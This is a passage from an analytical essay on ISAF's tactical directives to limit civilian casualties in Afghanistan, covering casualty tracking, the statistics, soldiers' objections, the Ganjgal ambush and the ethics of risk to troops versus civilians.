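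Outside pressure explains other cases poorly. On 6 July 2008 an American air strike in Nangarhar province killed 47 people escorting a bride to her wedding, according to Afghan investigators. The United States denied that they were civilians, and ISAF issued no new tactical directive until eight weeks later, after Azizabad. No single notorious incident explains McChrystal's order on night raids or Allen's instruction to presume that people were civilians. McChrystal's order came from what Afghans kept telling him. Public scandals mostly produced rules about bombing, while commanders found other problems by asking Afghans or reading their own investigations.

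### Who drafted the reforms

By Kolenda's account, both commanders and outside critics had a part in the drafting. McChrystal asked him to explore civilian protection further once they reached Kabul. There he met Rachel Reid of Human Rights Watch, Erica Gaston of CIVIC, and other advocates from the UN and private organisations. He and the advocates put together recommendations for reform with Colonel Rich Gross, McChrystal's chief legal adviser.

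Kolenda does not say which recommendations became orders. McChrystal's directive was largely familiar and came sixteen days after he took command, so the campaigners probably did not shape much of its wording. Their influence is easier to see in later changes. Gaston and Wright had asked for a common approach to paying victims' families and for quick public admissions of responsibility. ISAF later adopted common guidance on compensation, and its commanders became more willing to admit mistakes. CIVIC also proposed a Pentagon post devoted to civilian casualties. That required a decision in Washington, and the gap the post was meant to fill remained in 2010.

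This account of cooperation comes from people who took part in it. Kolenda wrote the 2016 report with Reid and Chris Rogers, a former CIVIC researcher, and all three look good in a story of shared success. Still, each side accepted findings that favoured the other. Reid and Rogers, the former campaigners, agreed that leadership from ISAF's generals mattered most, and Kolenda, the former officer, agreed that the force had needed outside information.

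Outside critics mainly supplied evidence that the force lacked or had rejected, and they made it politically harder to keep rejecting it. They could not write a rule for a patrol under fire. The Afghan parliamentarians who wanted to ban air strikes, for example, did not have to decide what a platoon with wounded men should do without them. Commanders supplied the exception for self-defence and the conditions for approving a strike, and only they could question a colonel the next morning about why he had ignored those conditions.

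Neither commanders' experience nor outside criticism had been enough alone. American officers had been gaining experience in Afghanistan since 2001, and Lieutenant General David Barno agreed his principles with Karzai years before the first ISAF directive. Yet Kolenda and colleagues judge that civilian harm was already helping the Taliban to grow between 2002 and 2004. Karzai's protests after 2005 also achieved little while commanders did not believe him. The rules tightened most effectively when a commander who already thought civilian deaths were losing the war faced critics who could show him where those deaths were happening. Field experience mattered partly because officers such as Kolenda learned from it to believe what Afghans told them.

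### Generals and the soldiers who fired

Crediting the restraint to "practitioners" is too broad, because their views differed by rank. Most senior leaders told the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* team that the 2009 directive encouraged alternatives to force without denying force to troops who needed it. Disagreement was most common below the rank of captain, among the people most likely to be under fire. Some in those ranks, including sergeants, understood and supported the policy. One platoon sergeant described his task as working out whether engaging would serve the greater good.

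People at different ranks saw different evidence. McChrystal had to face Karzai after a strike killed civilians, and could see deaths adding up across the country. A private saw the man who was shooting at him, and might leave the district before its people's anger led to new attacks. Battalion and task force commanders were in between, since they sent soldiers into fights and also had to meet the elders afterwards. Many of the changes units made themselves came from this level.

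The people releasing weapons could also show restraint that no general had ordered in the moment. AIN reports that a British Harrier pilot told to kill a Taliban bomb-maker had already launched two guided bombs when the man's vehicle stopped beside a compound with about six people outside. The ground commander could not say who they were, so the pilot steered the bombs into open ground. British procedures had prepared him for that choice, but he had to notice the people and decide within seconds.

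Soldiers on the ground influenced one revision, Petraeus's ban on added restrictions. Their complaints reached him through the Senate, so the troops, like Karzai and the campaigners, influenced the rules by making a problem politically damaging for the general who could fix it.

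## How were civilian casualties counted, and did they fall?

The dispute over Azizabad showed how little ISAF knew about the civilians its attacks harmed. Later in 2008 General McKiernan set up the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, a small office at ISAF headquarters. According to Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan*, ISAF created it to deal with allegations. Its staff gathered reports from the field, tried to verify claims, and kept the command informed. They did not have enough records to look for trends until late 2009.

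### From a unit's report to a new order

When troops thought their use of force might have hurt civilians, ISAF's standing procedure required them to send headquarters a first impression report, then a more detailed one. In some cases they also had to recommend whether to investigate. The tracking cell entered the incident in its central database, an Excel spreadsheet, and sorted the entries by date and type. Another headquarters office included the totals in its assessments for the ISAF commander, who could respond by changing a directive or asking for different training.

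For example, when the records showed that ISAF drivers were killing Afghans in many traffic accidents, McChrystal issued a directive on 30 August 2009 telling soldiers to avoid aggressive driving. This comes from an account of the cell that Lecolle, Sathyanarayanan and Volle-Marvaldi reprint in a case study for the ICRC. According to the same account, the cell's data also prompted the order on night raids, but this is less convincing because McChrystal attributed that order to Afghans' complaints.

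### What the cell could not find out

In 2010 the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* used the cell's records and found faults at every stage. Troops often never reached the places they had hit. One battalion's operations officer estimated that his unit managed to check for civilian casualties after only 10 to 15 percent of its air strikes and mortar or artillery fire, because of the terrain or because insurgents held the ground. The study recommended that headquarters displays show "unknown" instead of zero until someone had checked, because otherwise a strike that nobody had examined looked the same as a harmless one.

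The reports that did arrive varied widely. The procedure gave units little guidance on what to include, and many reports left out even how the shooter had identified the target. Units could enter an incident in ISAF's main operations log only if it was less than 12 hours old. After that, the cell learned of the incident only if the unit sent a first impression report.

The cell had a handful of staff, none of them trained in operations research, the statistical study of military operations. They could not confirm or clarify the reports that units sent them. One entry for April 2010 counted five dead people as civilians, though its description identified them as Afghan soldiers. Another classified an air attack as mortar and artillery fire. The cell also didn't count government employees as civilians if they died while doing their jobs, so it would have left out a teacher killed at work.

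Legal investigations usually gave the fullest account of an incident, but they belonged to individual nations and rarely reached the cell. In June 2010 the spreadsheet still marked the civilian deaths at Kunduz as unconfirmed, months after investigators had finished.

Because of these faults, nobody could answer simple questions from the ISAF commander. In February 2010 McChrystal was still asking whether the incidents in which American troops harmed civilians clustered in particular units, or depended on how long a unit had been in Afghanistan. The spreadsheet used six names for a single Marine formation, Task Force Leatherneck. The study team spent several days working out which units had taken part in four months of escalation-of-force incidents.

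The team found that in the first five months of 2010 an army brigade, Task Force Stryker, had a disproportionate number of incidents involving vehicles, while Leatherneck had a disproportionate number involving people on foot. But Stryker was responsible for securing roads in the south, where the fighting was heaviest, so it would have met more cars than most units however well its soldiers behaved. The team treated a high count as a reason to look at a unit more closely. The southern regional command's casualty manager was already independently watching for units with unusually high rates, and in several cases the command sent an expert to find out why and coach the troops.

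A few units recorded occasions when soldiers held their fire, which the study team called "non-barking dogs", but most felt they didn't have time. Without such records, nobody could say how often soldiers made the right decision when they faced a suspicious driver. A fall in shootings might have meant that soldiers were judging drivers better, or only that they were meeting fewer of them.

Even when the military drew a lesson from an incident, it often failed to pass the lesson on. Air Force researchers talked to fifty airmen in 2010 and found that virtually all of them knew about the bombing of Granai, but only four knew of any other air strike that had harmed civilians. The pilot, ground commander and air controllers involved in the Granai bombing had heard none of the lessons from it. Investigations were a poor way to collect lessons because many soldiers were wary of telling investigators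 everything. Their caution was reasonable, since some investigators recommended reprimands.

ISAF renamed the cell the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team in 2011 and gave it more staff and resources. The team also had closer contact with civil society, and its data informed recommendations for tactical directives and for training before deployment. Every Casualty notes that casualties caused by special operations forces and clandestine agencies were especially hard to account for. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from the US Joint Staff's division for studying recent operations, dates reliable figures only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. Comparisons with earlier years therefore rest on weaker evidence.

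### Air strikes, then checkpoints

Even poor records showed that air attacks were the largest problem, causing 60 percent of the civilian deaths for which American forces were responsible between 2007 and mid-2009. McChrystal's directive of July 2009 concentrated on air support, and aircrews began to ask more questions before they fired. Some asked for the initials of the soldier who had identified the target, so that they knew who was responsible for the decision. They had previously done this when a bomb would land close to friendly troops.

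In the year after the directive, air attacks harmed civilians about half as often as in the six months before it. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* also compared the first half of 2010 with the first half of 2009, to allow for the winter lull in fighting. Civilian casualties from all air attacks fell by about half, with a drop of 73 percent for fixed-wing aircraft and 30 percent for helicopters. The study team thought this more striking because ISAF had more troops and conducted more operations in 2010.

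The 73 percent figure probably overstates the directive's effect. The first half of 2009 included the bombing of Granai, so casualties would have dropped sharply even without the directive if no similar disaster had occurred the following year. The number of incidents is a better guide because Granai counts only once, and it also fell, by about half.

The helicopter figures are harder to interpret. One attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan province in February 2010 killed 23 civilians and wounded 12, which accounts for much of the difference from jets. The study is also inconsistent, since the team wrote in a later chapter that casualties from helicopters had risen over the previous 18 months. The team wondered whether units had started using helicopters against compounds that they would once have bombed from jets. It couldn't find out, because army helicopter crews used PowerPoint slides to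 describe their attacks, and nobody stored the slides centrally.

The total number of civilians harmed by ISAF hardly changed between the start of 2009 and the middle of 2010, though it fell relative to the number of troops and operations. Casualties from air strikes fell, while those from shootings at checkpoints and convoys and from other ground fire rose. In the first half of 2010, the checkpoint and convoy shootings, known as escalation of force incidents, became the largest cause of casualties attributed to ISAF, and the analysts turned their attention to them.

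They looked at how far away the victims had been in 36 escalation-of-force incidents that hurt civilians between January and May 2010. Most of the deaths occurred at between 20 and 100 metres, where soldiers had few ways to stop a person or a car without killing someone. The Marine Corps was sending its troops plastic shields and shin-guards, which protect against a crowd throwing stones but are little use against a car that may contain a bomb. Officers in the south also believed that the ban on warning shots had increased casualties by removing a step before lethal fire.

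The study team recommended more consistent signals across ISAF, better equipment for stopping people at those distances, and a campaign to explain the procedures to Afghans. The American military later added checkpoint exercises and more practice with non-lethal weapons to its training for Afghanistan. JCOA credits improved guidance and training for the fall in ISAF-caused casualties, but gives no separate figure for checkpoints. American troops had faced the same problem in Iraq, where they killed 139 civilians and injured 488 in such incidents in the first half of 2005. JCOA found that the lessons from Iraq did not appear to have reached Afghanistan.

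In February 2010 the tracking cell began to note in its spreadsheet whether Afghan forces had taken part in each operation that harmed civilians. Over the next four months, units supplied this information for 78 incidents, and in 53 of them ISAF troops had been operating without Afghan partners. Only about 42 percent of ISAF's operations were conducted without Afghan partners, so these operations were about three times as likely as partnered ones to lead to a civilian casualty incident.

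This seems to support the directives' requirement for Afghan partners. But the study team warned that units may have taken partners on their easier operations. The records also did not distinguish between operations that Afghans had helped to plan and those that a few Afghan soldiers had only accompanied.

### A special operations unit that harmed fewer civilians

Between 2007 and mid-2009, special operations forces caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, including those from air strikes they directed. One of the two main American elements, a counterterrorism force called Task Force 3-10, then changed how it selected and carried out its operations. Its legal staff reviewed investigations of past incidents and shared the lessons within the command. Special operations troops also became more likely to stay at a raid site until the unit responsible for the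 area arrived, which made it easier to establish who had been hurt.

The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* measured the task force's civilian casualties per operation, its own casualties per operation, and the share of operations that ended in a "jackpot", meaning that the force got the person it was after. It concluded that the force had significantly reduced civilian casualties while remaining at least as effective. The Pentagon blacked out the rates before releasing the study, so outsiders cannot judge how much casualties fell or whether the force had begun to choose easier targets.

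Better identification of targets could plausibly both protect civilians and help the mission. JCOA found that the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan was misidentification, where troops attacked civilians they believed were insurgents. A raid on the wrong house may kill a family, and it also leaves the insurgent free. Better identification would not help a patrol under fire from insurgents in a farmhouse with a family inside.

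In *Improving Lethal Action*, Lewis (2014) says that analysis of this kind reduced civilian casualties in Afghanistan and improved mission success, but only after the military had failed to learn for years. Lewis was also the lead analyst on the 2010 study and wrote the JCOA paper, so the three documents do not independently confirm the result, although he had unusually good access to the data.

Task Force 3-10 did not report to ISAF and sent nothing to the tracking cell. It learned from its own incidents without the system ISAF had built for that.

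### How far the numbers fell

The longest comparison uses the UN mission's count of civilian deaths caused by all pro-government forces, foreign and Afghan. Lecolle and colleagues reprint totals of 828 in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 316 in 2012.

Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, says that the number of civilians killed by ISAF fell by 69 percent between 2008 and 2012. In his foreword to the longer report he wrote with Reid and Rogers, he gives the same change as a share of all civilian deaths, from 39 percent to 9 percent. His 2008 figure appears to be too high because he attributes all 828 deaths to international forces, whereas the account that Lecolle and colleagues reprint includes deaths caused by Afghan forces in that total. If both years include Afghan forces, deaths fell from 828 to 316, which is still a large drop of 62 percent.

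The change in ISAF's share of civilian deaths also reflects what insurgents did, because the share would shrink if they killed more people, even if ISAF's own conduct stayed the same. By Kolenda's figures, deaths caused by ISAF fell 69 percent, from 828 to about 257. If total civilian deaths had stayed at their 2008 level, those 257 would have been 12 percent of the total instead of 9 percent. Most of the drop in ISAF's share therefore came from this fall.

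ISAF's own records continue to 2013. Neil Shortland, a research psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, obtained them from the British Ministry of Defence, and Science made them public in 2014. They show that deaths from ISAF air strikes fell by 82 percent in three years, while deaths caused by all sides rose.

| What was counted | Whose count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
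| Deaths caused by all pro-government forces | UN | 828 (2008) | 316 (2012) |
| Deaths caused by ISAF air strikes | ISAF | 89 (2010) | 16 (2013) |
| Civilian deaths from all sides | ISAF | 1,320 (2011) | 1,685 (2013) |

Deaths per air strike also fell by half between 2010 and 2013. But the data set records civilian casualties, so this figure may cover only the strikes that harmed someone. If so, it shows that those strikes became less deadly, but not whether the average strike became safer.

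The UN and ISAF counts do not form a consistent series. Kolenda's percentages imply well over 2,500 civilian deaths in 2012, far more than ISAF recorded even in 2013, the year of its highest count. ISAF relied on reports from its own soldiers, who would not have seen many of the people killed by insurgents.

ISAF also revised its figures as investigations progressed. Science compared two versions of the 2010 data and found that the later one attributed 15 percent more casualties to ISAF and 7 percent fewer to insurgents.

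The war as a whole was becoming more dangerous for Afghans. Insurgents caused two-thirds of the civilian casualties that ISAF recorded in 2013. They carried out 868 attacks with improvised bombs that year, 50 percent more than in 2010.

A casualty count also cannot show how much force a commander should use. Shortland and colleagues argue in *Recounting the Dead* (2019) that some civilian casualties are inevitable when an army fights insurgents who live among the population, and that too little force gives insurgents time to rebuild and recruit. A commander could bring ISAF's count of civilian casualties close to zero by keeping his troops in their bases, but the insurgents might then kill more people.

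### What else could explain the fall

Changes in troop numbers cannot explain the early improvement. ISAF was still growing in 2009 and 2010, and more soldiers meant more patrols and checkpoints where they could harm civilians. The withdrawal that President Obama announced in June 2011 may have contributed later. By September 2012 the Afghan government was leading more than 80 percent of security operations, so foreign troops had fewer occasions to harm civilians. Kolenda reports that civilian deaths caused by international forces fell 41 percent between 2010 and 2012, and some of that fall may be due to the handover.

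Civilian deaths caused by ISAF and Afghan forces combined fell until 2012, when there were 316, so Afghan forces had not simply taken ISAF's place in causing them. Afghan forces took the lead across the country in 2013. Kolenda writes that they then harmed growing numbers of civilians by using artillery and mortars in populated areas, and that ground fighting became longer and more common without ISAF's more precise weapons. After the handover, a fall in ISAF's own count was much weaker evidence that Afghans were safer from the forces on their government's side.

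The tracking cell was probably responsible for only part of the fall in the UN count between 2008 and 2012. Nearly half of that fall had happened by the end of 2009, when the cell was just beginning to have enough data to analyse trends. McChrystal's directive was in force for only the second half of that year. The UN mission attributed the 2009 decrease to measures taken by international forces, which could include McKiernan's directives as well as McChrystal's.

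The difference between casualties from air strikes and those at checkpoints is better evidence that the directives had an effect. The growing force and intense fighting should have increased both, but only checkpoint casualties rose.

In 2017 the United States loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, and by 2019 air strikes were killing far more civilians. Neta Crawford of the Costs of War project, which studies the consequences of America's wars since 2001, connected the increase to the looser rules. American aircraft were also dropping many more bombs, so the rise does not show that crews took less care with each strike. But the new rules were meant to allow more strikes, which would have put more civilians at risk even if crews had been as careful as before.

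## Why did soldiers object, and did the rules endanger them?

Many of the soldiers who had to hold their fire still objected to the rules even as civilian casualties fell. In June 2010 a New York Times reporter travelled with American troops in southern Afghanistan and described their complaints in an article that NBC News carried as *General faces unease from 'handcuffed' troops*. An Army sergeant said he wished for generals who remembered what it was like to serve in a platoon.

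An Army major who had commanded an infantry company said that firefights used to last about half an hour. The Taliban would ambush a patrol and slip away while the patrol leader was organising artillery and aircraft. Once that support became harder to get, the insurgents had less reason to leave. Some fights went on for hours, with both sides using rifles on ground the Taliban knew better.

A Marine lieutenant who fought at Marja, in Helmand province, had almost stopped asking for aircraft. He spent too long on the radio justifying each request, and the aircraft came late or not at all, or the pilots were reluctant to bomb. Several infantrymen said that pilots often could not attack a building or tree line unless the pilots themselves saw insurgents firing from it. Some patrol leaders therefore had soldiers step briefly into the open to draw fire once an aircraft had arrived.

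Soldiers also thought the rules helped the Taliban. Limits on entering homes made it easier for insurgents to hide, meet and store weapons. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* team heard a similar complaint about the duty to check for dead civilians after a strike, which let insurgents anticipate the troops' return and prepare an ambush. Some units said they would not carry out a mission if they could not make the check afterwards. Others said breaking off a fight gave the enemy time to regroup and kill someone else.

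When the team pressed soldiers and marines for specifics, most described delays in air support or the fear of delays. Most ground troops expected the support to come eventually. Marine units in the south said the directive had denied them fire support when they wanted it, but not when they needed it. That is only partly reassuring, because a patrol may not know it needs an aircraft until it is too late for one to help. The team could not poll troops systematically, so it could not say how common each complaint was.

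### The complaint reaches Washington

Public criticism began within days of McChrystal's directive. Captain Michael Waldrop, a former ground commander in Afghanistan, wrote in the Orlando Sentinel on 9 July 2009 that many more of his men would have died without air support. A week later, a column in The Washington Times (2009) took up his argument and added that Helmand had only 650 Afghan troops, too few to accompany every search of a compound.

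The column also argued that the best way to protect civilians was to defeat the insurgents quickly. It cited Iraq, where civilian deaths fell from 25,774 in 2006 to 8,315 in 2008 as the United States sent more troops. But Petraeus led that campaign using the same counterinsurgency doctrine that McChrystal was applying in Afghanistan, so the Iraqi figures are weak evidence against the doctrine.

Bereaved parents were harder for politicians to ignore. John Bernard's son Joshua, a marine, died five weeks after McChrystal tightened the rules. Bernard told the Sun Journal in 2009 that the way the war was fought had to change before President Obama sent more troops. Senator Susan Collins promised Bernard at the funeral to pass on his letter about the rules, and she raised it with Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a hearing that September. The Marine Corps Times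 article *Families outraged over engagement restrictions* describes Bernard as one of a growing group of parents who supported the war but thought the rules left troops vulnerable.

The parents of another soldier, Ben Osborn, told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that he had complained about the rules soon after he deployed that April, saying he felt "more like a Peace Corps worker than a warrior". After his death, his comrades told his father that they shared his concerns.

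*The Runaway General*, Rolling Stone's profile of McChrystal (Hastings, 2010), described soldiers at a small outpost called JFM who were angry about the death of a comrade named Ingram. He had died in a house that the Taliban often used as a fighting position. His commanders had repeatedly asked to tear it down, but their superiors had refused because of the new restrictions. "Nobody was coming back to live in them," Staff Sergeant Kennith Hicks said of such houses.

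### The ambush at Ganjgal

By then, critics could cite a battle at Ganjgal, a village in Kunar province near the Pakistani border. Before dawn on 8 September 2009, about a hundred Afghan soldiers, border police and American advisers set out for the village, whose elders had publicly disavowed the Taliban. The Afghans planned to search the village and then meet the elders. The advisers had no artillery or aircraft of their own and depended on a battalion headquarters of the Army's 10th Mountain Division at Joyce, a nearby base.

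As the column approached, the lights in the village went out. Insurgents opened fire from the houses and the surrounding slopes with machine guns, mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013) puts their number at up to 60, and Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) at 100 to 150. The command group soon lost contact with three marines, a Navy corpsman and an interpreter at the front.

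Captain William Swenson, an adviser to the border police, called for artillery and then for white phosphorus smoke to hide a retreat. According to an Army News Service account, he was repeatedly refused the smoke because it would land too near civilians. The closest shells fell 400 metres away, too far to hide anyone. He heard at least three times that helicopters were still 15 minutes away. Three insurgents came within 50 metres. One demanded that the Americans surrender, and Swenson threw a grenade at them.

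Helicopters arrived after more than an hour. Swenson and several others then drove back under fire to collect the wounded and look for the missing men. Around noon a helicopter crew spotted their bodies. First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, Gunnery Sergeant Edwin Johnson, Staff Sergeant Aaron Kenefick and the corpsman, James Layton, had died, as had eight Afghan soldiers and an Afghan interpreter. Swenson's partner, Sergeant First Class Kenneth Westbrook, died of complications a month later.

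The survivors blamed the directive. Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter pinned down with them in the ambush, wrote that the troops had told American commanders the targets were not near the village, but the commanders still cited the new rules and refused artillery support. Long War Journal's *4 Marines, 9 Afghan troops killed in Kunar ambush* (2009) quotes his account. Swenson told investigators within days that the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve fire. He said the power to approve it lay "at an echelon above reality".

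### What the investigators found

An Army colonel and a Marine colonel investigated the ambush and blamed the headquarters. Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops* reprints a McClatchy report on their findings. The base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. The two most senior officers remaining, both majors, were not continually present in the operations centre, and a captain from the night shift was in charge for more than four hours.

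Artillery fired only four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and the headquarters authorised no more between 6:39 a.m. and 4:15 p.m. An officer also refused to send a helicopter gunship that was minutes away, because the request had not gone through his brigade headquarters and the aircraft was assigned to another operation. The colonels accepted that he had followed procedure, but called the decision "devastating in its consequences". The four Americans at the front probably died during the wait for air support. The majors also decided not to send a relief force.

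A sergeant responsible for fire support and an Air Force controller in the headquarters both tried early on to help, but more senior officers overruled them, according to the official summary quoted in *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010). The summary also criticised the headquarters for showing less commitment to partner units than to its own. Three officers received reprimands.

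The colonels found that McChrystal's directive had not caused the lack of artillery support. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* agreed, noting that the directive specifically permitted force in circumstances like these. The directive may still have influenced the officers who refused. One of the majors cited the village's proximity as a reason for denying further fire, along with garbled radio messages and uncertainty about where friendly troops were.

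*Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) argues that the officers were probably more afraid of hitting their own side than of killing civilians. This is plausible because the headquarters had lost track of the battle, but it does not explain why Swenson heard that his smoke would land too near civilians. Swenson also told investigators that the battalion used its artillery more freely after Ganjgal. The directive was still in force, so if he was right, the officers could have been less cautious all along.

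Swenson later recalled people telling him that his comments on the battle had made him "powerful enemies". The recommendation that he receive the Medal of Honor, the highest American award for valour, disappeared, and he alleged that someone had purged it from an official database. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that an awards office had failed to forward it, and found no evidence that any senior official had lost or delayed it. Swenson received the medal in October 2013.

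### How limits grew on the way down

The study team found a similar misunderstanding elsewhere. Soldiers had to follow both McChrystal's directive and the stricter rules that officers below him had added, and they tended to call all of it the tactical directive. Those officers had reason to be cautious, since a civilian death could lead to an investigation, while refusing a request usually would not. The team wrote that the directive had become a "lightning rod" for almost any complaint about operations.

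Sending decisions up the chain of command also gave them to people who knew less about the fight. In one engagement, an air controller had dropped several 500-pound bombs on a compound without the effect he wanted, so he asked whether the aircraft had a 2,000-pound bomb. It did, and the staff watching from the operations centre shouted with satisfaction. Their operations officer, who had not been following closely, took the shout as a sign of over-aggression and told the controller to use another 500-pound bomb.

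Misunderstanding the directive did not always stop an attack. Elders helped one unit confirm by phone that the residents of an occupied compound had left, and the unit then struck it. The unit wrongly thought the directive prohibited the strike, but went ahead because it seemed to serve McChrystal's wider purpose.

A soldier at JFM showed Hastings a list of regulations that limited where his platoon could patrol. The released text of the 2009 directive contains no such limit. The refusal to demolish the house where Ingram died may have had a similar cause. A 2010 review found that many junior officers believed they could never strike abandoned homes, according to a Guardian report quoted in Truthdig's *Petraeus Fires Off First Set of Guidelines to Troops in Afghanistan*.

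Elite units feared inquiries too. An Army Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro (*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, 2017) that his men complied with the rules largely because they did not want to be responsible for shutting down their task force. He thought an inquiry by President Karzai would usually support the accusations against them, however well a raid had gone. On a raid in Ghazni province in 2010, Rangers shot a gunman, and the bullets passed through him and hit a woman who was out of sight behind him. An Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that the Americans had not been in any danger.

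Petraeus promised senators in June 2010 that he would look "very hard" at the troops' concerns, according to CBS News' *Petraeus Vows Review of Army Engagement Rules*. His August directive banned added restrictions, and officials thought it might help troops who had avoided calling in aircraft even when it was appropriate, according to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*. But the ban covered only added rules, so an officer who feared an inquiry could still turn down a request for aircraft or take too long to approve it.

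### The quarrel over courageous restraint

McChrystal's headquarters also promoted "courageous restraint", meaning that a soldier accepted danger to himself to avoid harming civilians. The ISAF team that explained counterinsurgency to the troops wrote that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in the south, proposed a medal for such restraint. He saw it as an act of discipline and courage much like those that already earned medals in combat.

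The medal never gained wide support within ISAF. Felter and Shapiro attributed much of the resistance to training and habit, since armies had traditionally rewarded soldiers for aggressive action against the enemy. One American infantry officer said the first directives were the hardest to accept because troops had been used to "total freedom of maneuver" in Iraq. A senior British sergeant in Sangin, in Helmand, agreed that troops had killed too many civilians, but complained that people were shooting at his men and "we are not allowed to shoot back". No directive prohibited self-defence, so he was either exaggerating or following a stricter rule that someone else had set.

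A medal would also have been hard to award fairly. A soldier who spares a man who turns out to be a farmer may have nothing to report, and one who spares an insurgent may be killed. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* suggested using existing medals or a mention in a unit newsletter, which would at least have avoided an argument over a new decoration.

McChrystal thought experience persuaded soldiers better than awards did. He told Felter and Shapiro that the troops who understood the policy were those who had spent a long time in one area and dealt with its people. A unit that arrived by helicopter for a night had less chance to learn this way.

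### Did more soldiers die because of the rules?

July 2010 was the deadliest month of the war up to then for American troops, and McChrystal's directive was in force all month. Critics could reasonably ask whether the directive was to blame, but the death toll alone cannot show whether it was. Obama had ordered 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan the previous December, so there were more soldiers for insurgents to attack. American forces had also begun a major offensive at Marja in February.

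Insurgent attacks were already increasing before McChrystal changed the rules. According to ISAF figures that Felter and Shapiro cite, attacks from January to May 2009 were 21 to 78 percent more frequent than a year earlier, depending on the region. Deaths would probably have risen that summer under any directive.

Dividing deaths by the number of troops would correct for the size of the force, but not for where the troops went. Helmand was a focus of the reinforcement and one of the most violent provinces, so the average soldier's risk could rise even if the rules had no effect. The death rate would also include soldiers killed by buried bombs. McChrystal's limits on the support that troops could call on in a firefight would not directly affect those deaths, and Hastings reports that the number of such bombs had doubled by June 2010. A fair test would compare soldiers' casualties in similar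 firefights with and without air support.

Felter and Shapiro calculate that ISAF harmed about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the directive and about 0.02 afterwards, but they give no equivalent figures for soldiers. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* has such figures for Task Force 3-10, but the Pentagon withheld them.

Individual cases suggest that the rules could endanger soldiers. A Ranger company took fire from a two-storey compound, and one man was seriously wounded. The Rangers' grenades and rockets could not get through the thick walls, so they asked for a missile from an Apache helicopter overhead. Their superiors refused and ordered them to withdraw. Felter and Shapiro do not say whether anyone else was hurt, but the Rangers had to leave with a badly wounded man while the gunmen were still alive.

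Restraint may have saved soldiers elsewhere. In January 2010 a crowd in the Garmsir district of Helmand threw rocks and bricks at marines over a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several marines suffered concussions and other serious injuries, but none fired, although their rules allowed it. In the following months the battalion was among the best in Afghanistan at finding buried bombs, and its commanders credited tips from local people. One battalion's success is weak evidence, and Felter may be partial because he had led the ISAF team that promoted courageous restraint. But he and Shapiro also found statistical signs that killing civilians led to more attacks.

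The two scholars partly agree with the soldiers that the limits on firepower protected the Taliban too. They write that the limits probably contributed to the rise in civilian deaths over the following year, most of which the Taliban caused. Their own data offer only limited support for that link. Insurgents harmed about 0.15 civilians per combat incident throughout 2009, so the average fight did not become more dangerous for civilians. There may have been more fights because insurgents survived to start them, but the number of fights was already rising before the directive.

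Slow or refused support probably put some patrols in greater danger. It is unknown whether the rules led to more soldiers' deaths overall than they prevented.

### How much risk do soldiers owe civilians?

Even a reliable count would not settle how much risk is fair. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state must accept greater risk to its own soldiers to limit harm to civilians. Felter and Shapiro retell his example, which comes from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. Troops clearing a French town are about to throw a grenade into a cellar. Shouting first would let a family hiding there answer, but it would also give a hidden German soldier the chance to shoot. Walzer holds that the troops must shout. The soldier wrote that killing a family without warning would have felt like murder.

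Captain Waldrop, drawing on what he had seen happen to the men under his command, objected that restricting air strikes put soldiers' lives at greater risk and that senior commands with no idea of the situation had let enemies go free. Critics now argue similarly that in large wars, restraint beyond what the law requires causes hesitation and gets soldiers killed, according to War on the Rocks. Their argument also has moral force, because a government owes protection to the people it sends to fight, who cannot leave when they think the risk is too high.

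Petraeus tried to protect both troops and civilians. He told the Senate it was a "moral imperative" to use every asset to protect the troops, and Felter and Shapiro read his directive as giving equal moral weight to protecting them and Afghan civilians. A sergeant still could not decide whether to shout into the cellar from that principle alone.

McChrystal's argument was narrower than Walzer's. He asked soldiers to accept risk because he thought it would help win the war and make them safer in the long run. If it did neither, his argument would fail. Walzer's argument did not depend on either benefit, since the French family's death would have made almost no difference to the outcome of the First World War.

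Walzer's example is less useful against Waldrop's complaint about distant commanders. The soldier at the cellar door takes the risk himself and can judge how great it is. At Ganjgal, Swenson and his men were under fire, but officers who had lost track of the battle decided how much smoke they could have.

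## Does killing civilians strengthen an insurgency?

McChrystal argued for restraint because he believed that killing civilians would lose the war. The field manual supported this belief with an illustration but no data. Economists and political scientists have since tested it against records from Afghanistan, Iraq, Vietnam and Chechnya. Most of the studies found more insurgent attacks after government forces harmed civilians or bombed the places where they lived, but a few found fewer attacks, and the size of the effect is far less certain than its direction.

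Heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and attacks, so districts with more of one would have more of the other even if no resident ever changed sides. That correlation is therefore not enough to show that killing civilians strengthens an insurgency. Researchers instead compare similar places where one suffered civilian deaths or bombing and the other didn't, for reasons unrelated to the strength of the local insurgents.

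### How a death could lead to more attacks

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) collects three explanations from earlier writing for how killing civilians could strengthen an insurgency, each with different predictions: revenge, recruitment and the loss of information from the public. Defense Secretary Robert Gates raised a broader worry in January 2009, telling senators that Afghans might come to see the Americans as "part of the problem".

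| Mechanism | What people do | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Relatives and neighbours of the victims take up arms | A lasting rise in attacks near the incident |
| Recruitment | People who hear about the deaths become readier to join | A lasting rise, in other districts too |
| Loss of tips | Residents stop telling troops about bombs and fighters | A quick rise near the incident, which then fades |
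| Loss of political support | Elders, officials and allied governments stop cooperating | Possibly no change in attacks |

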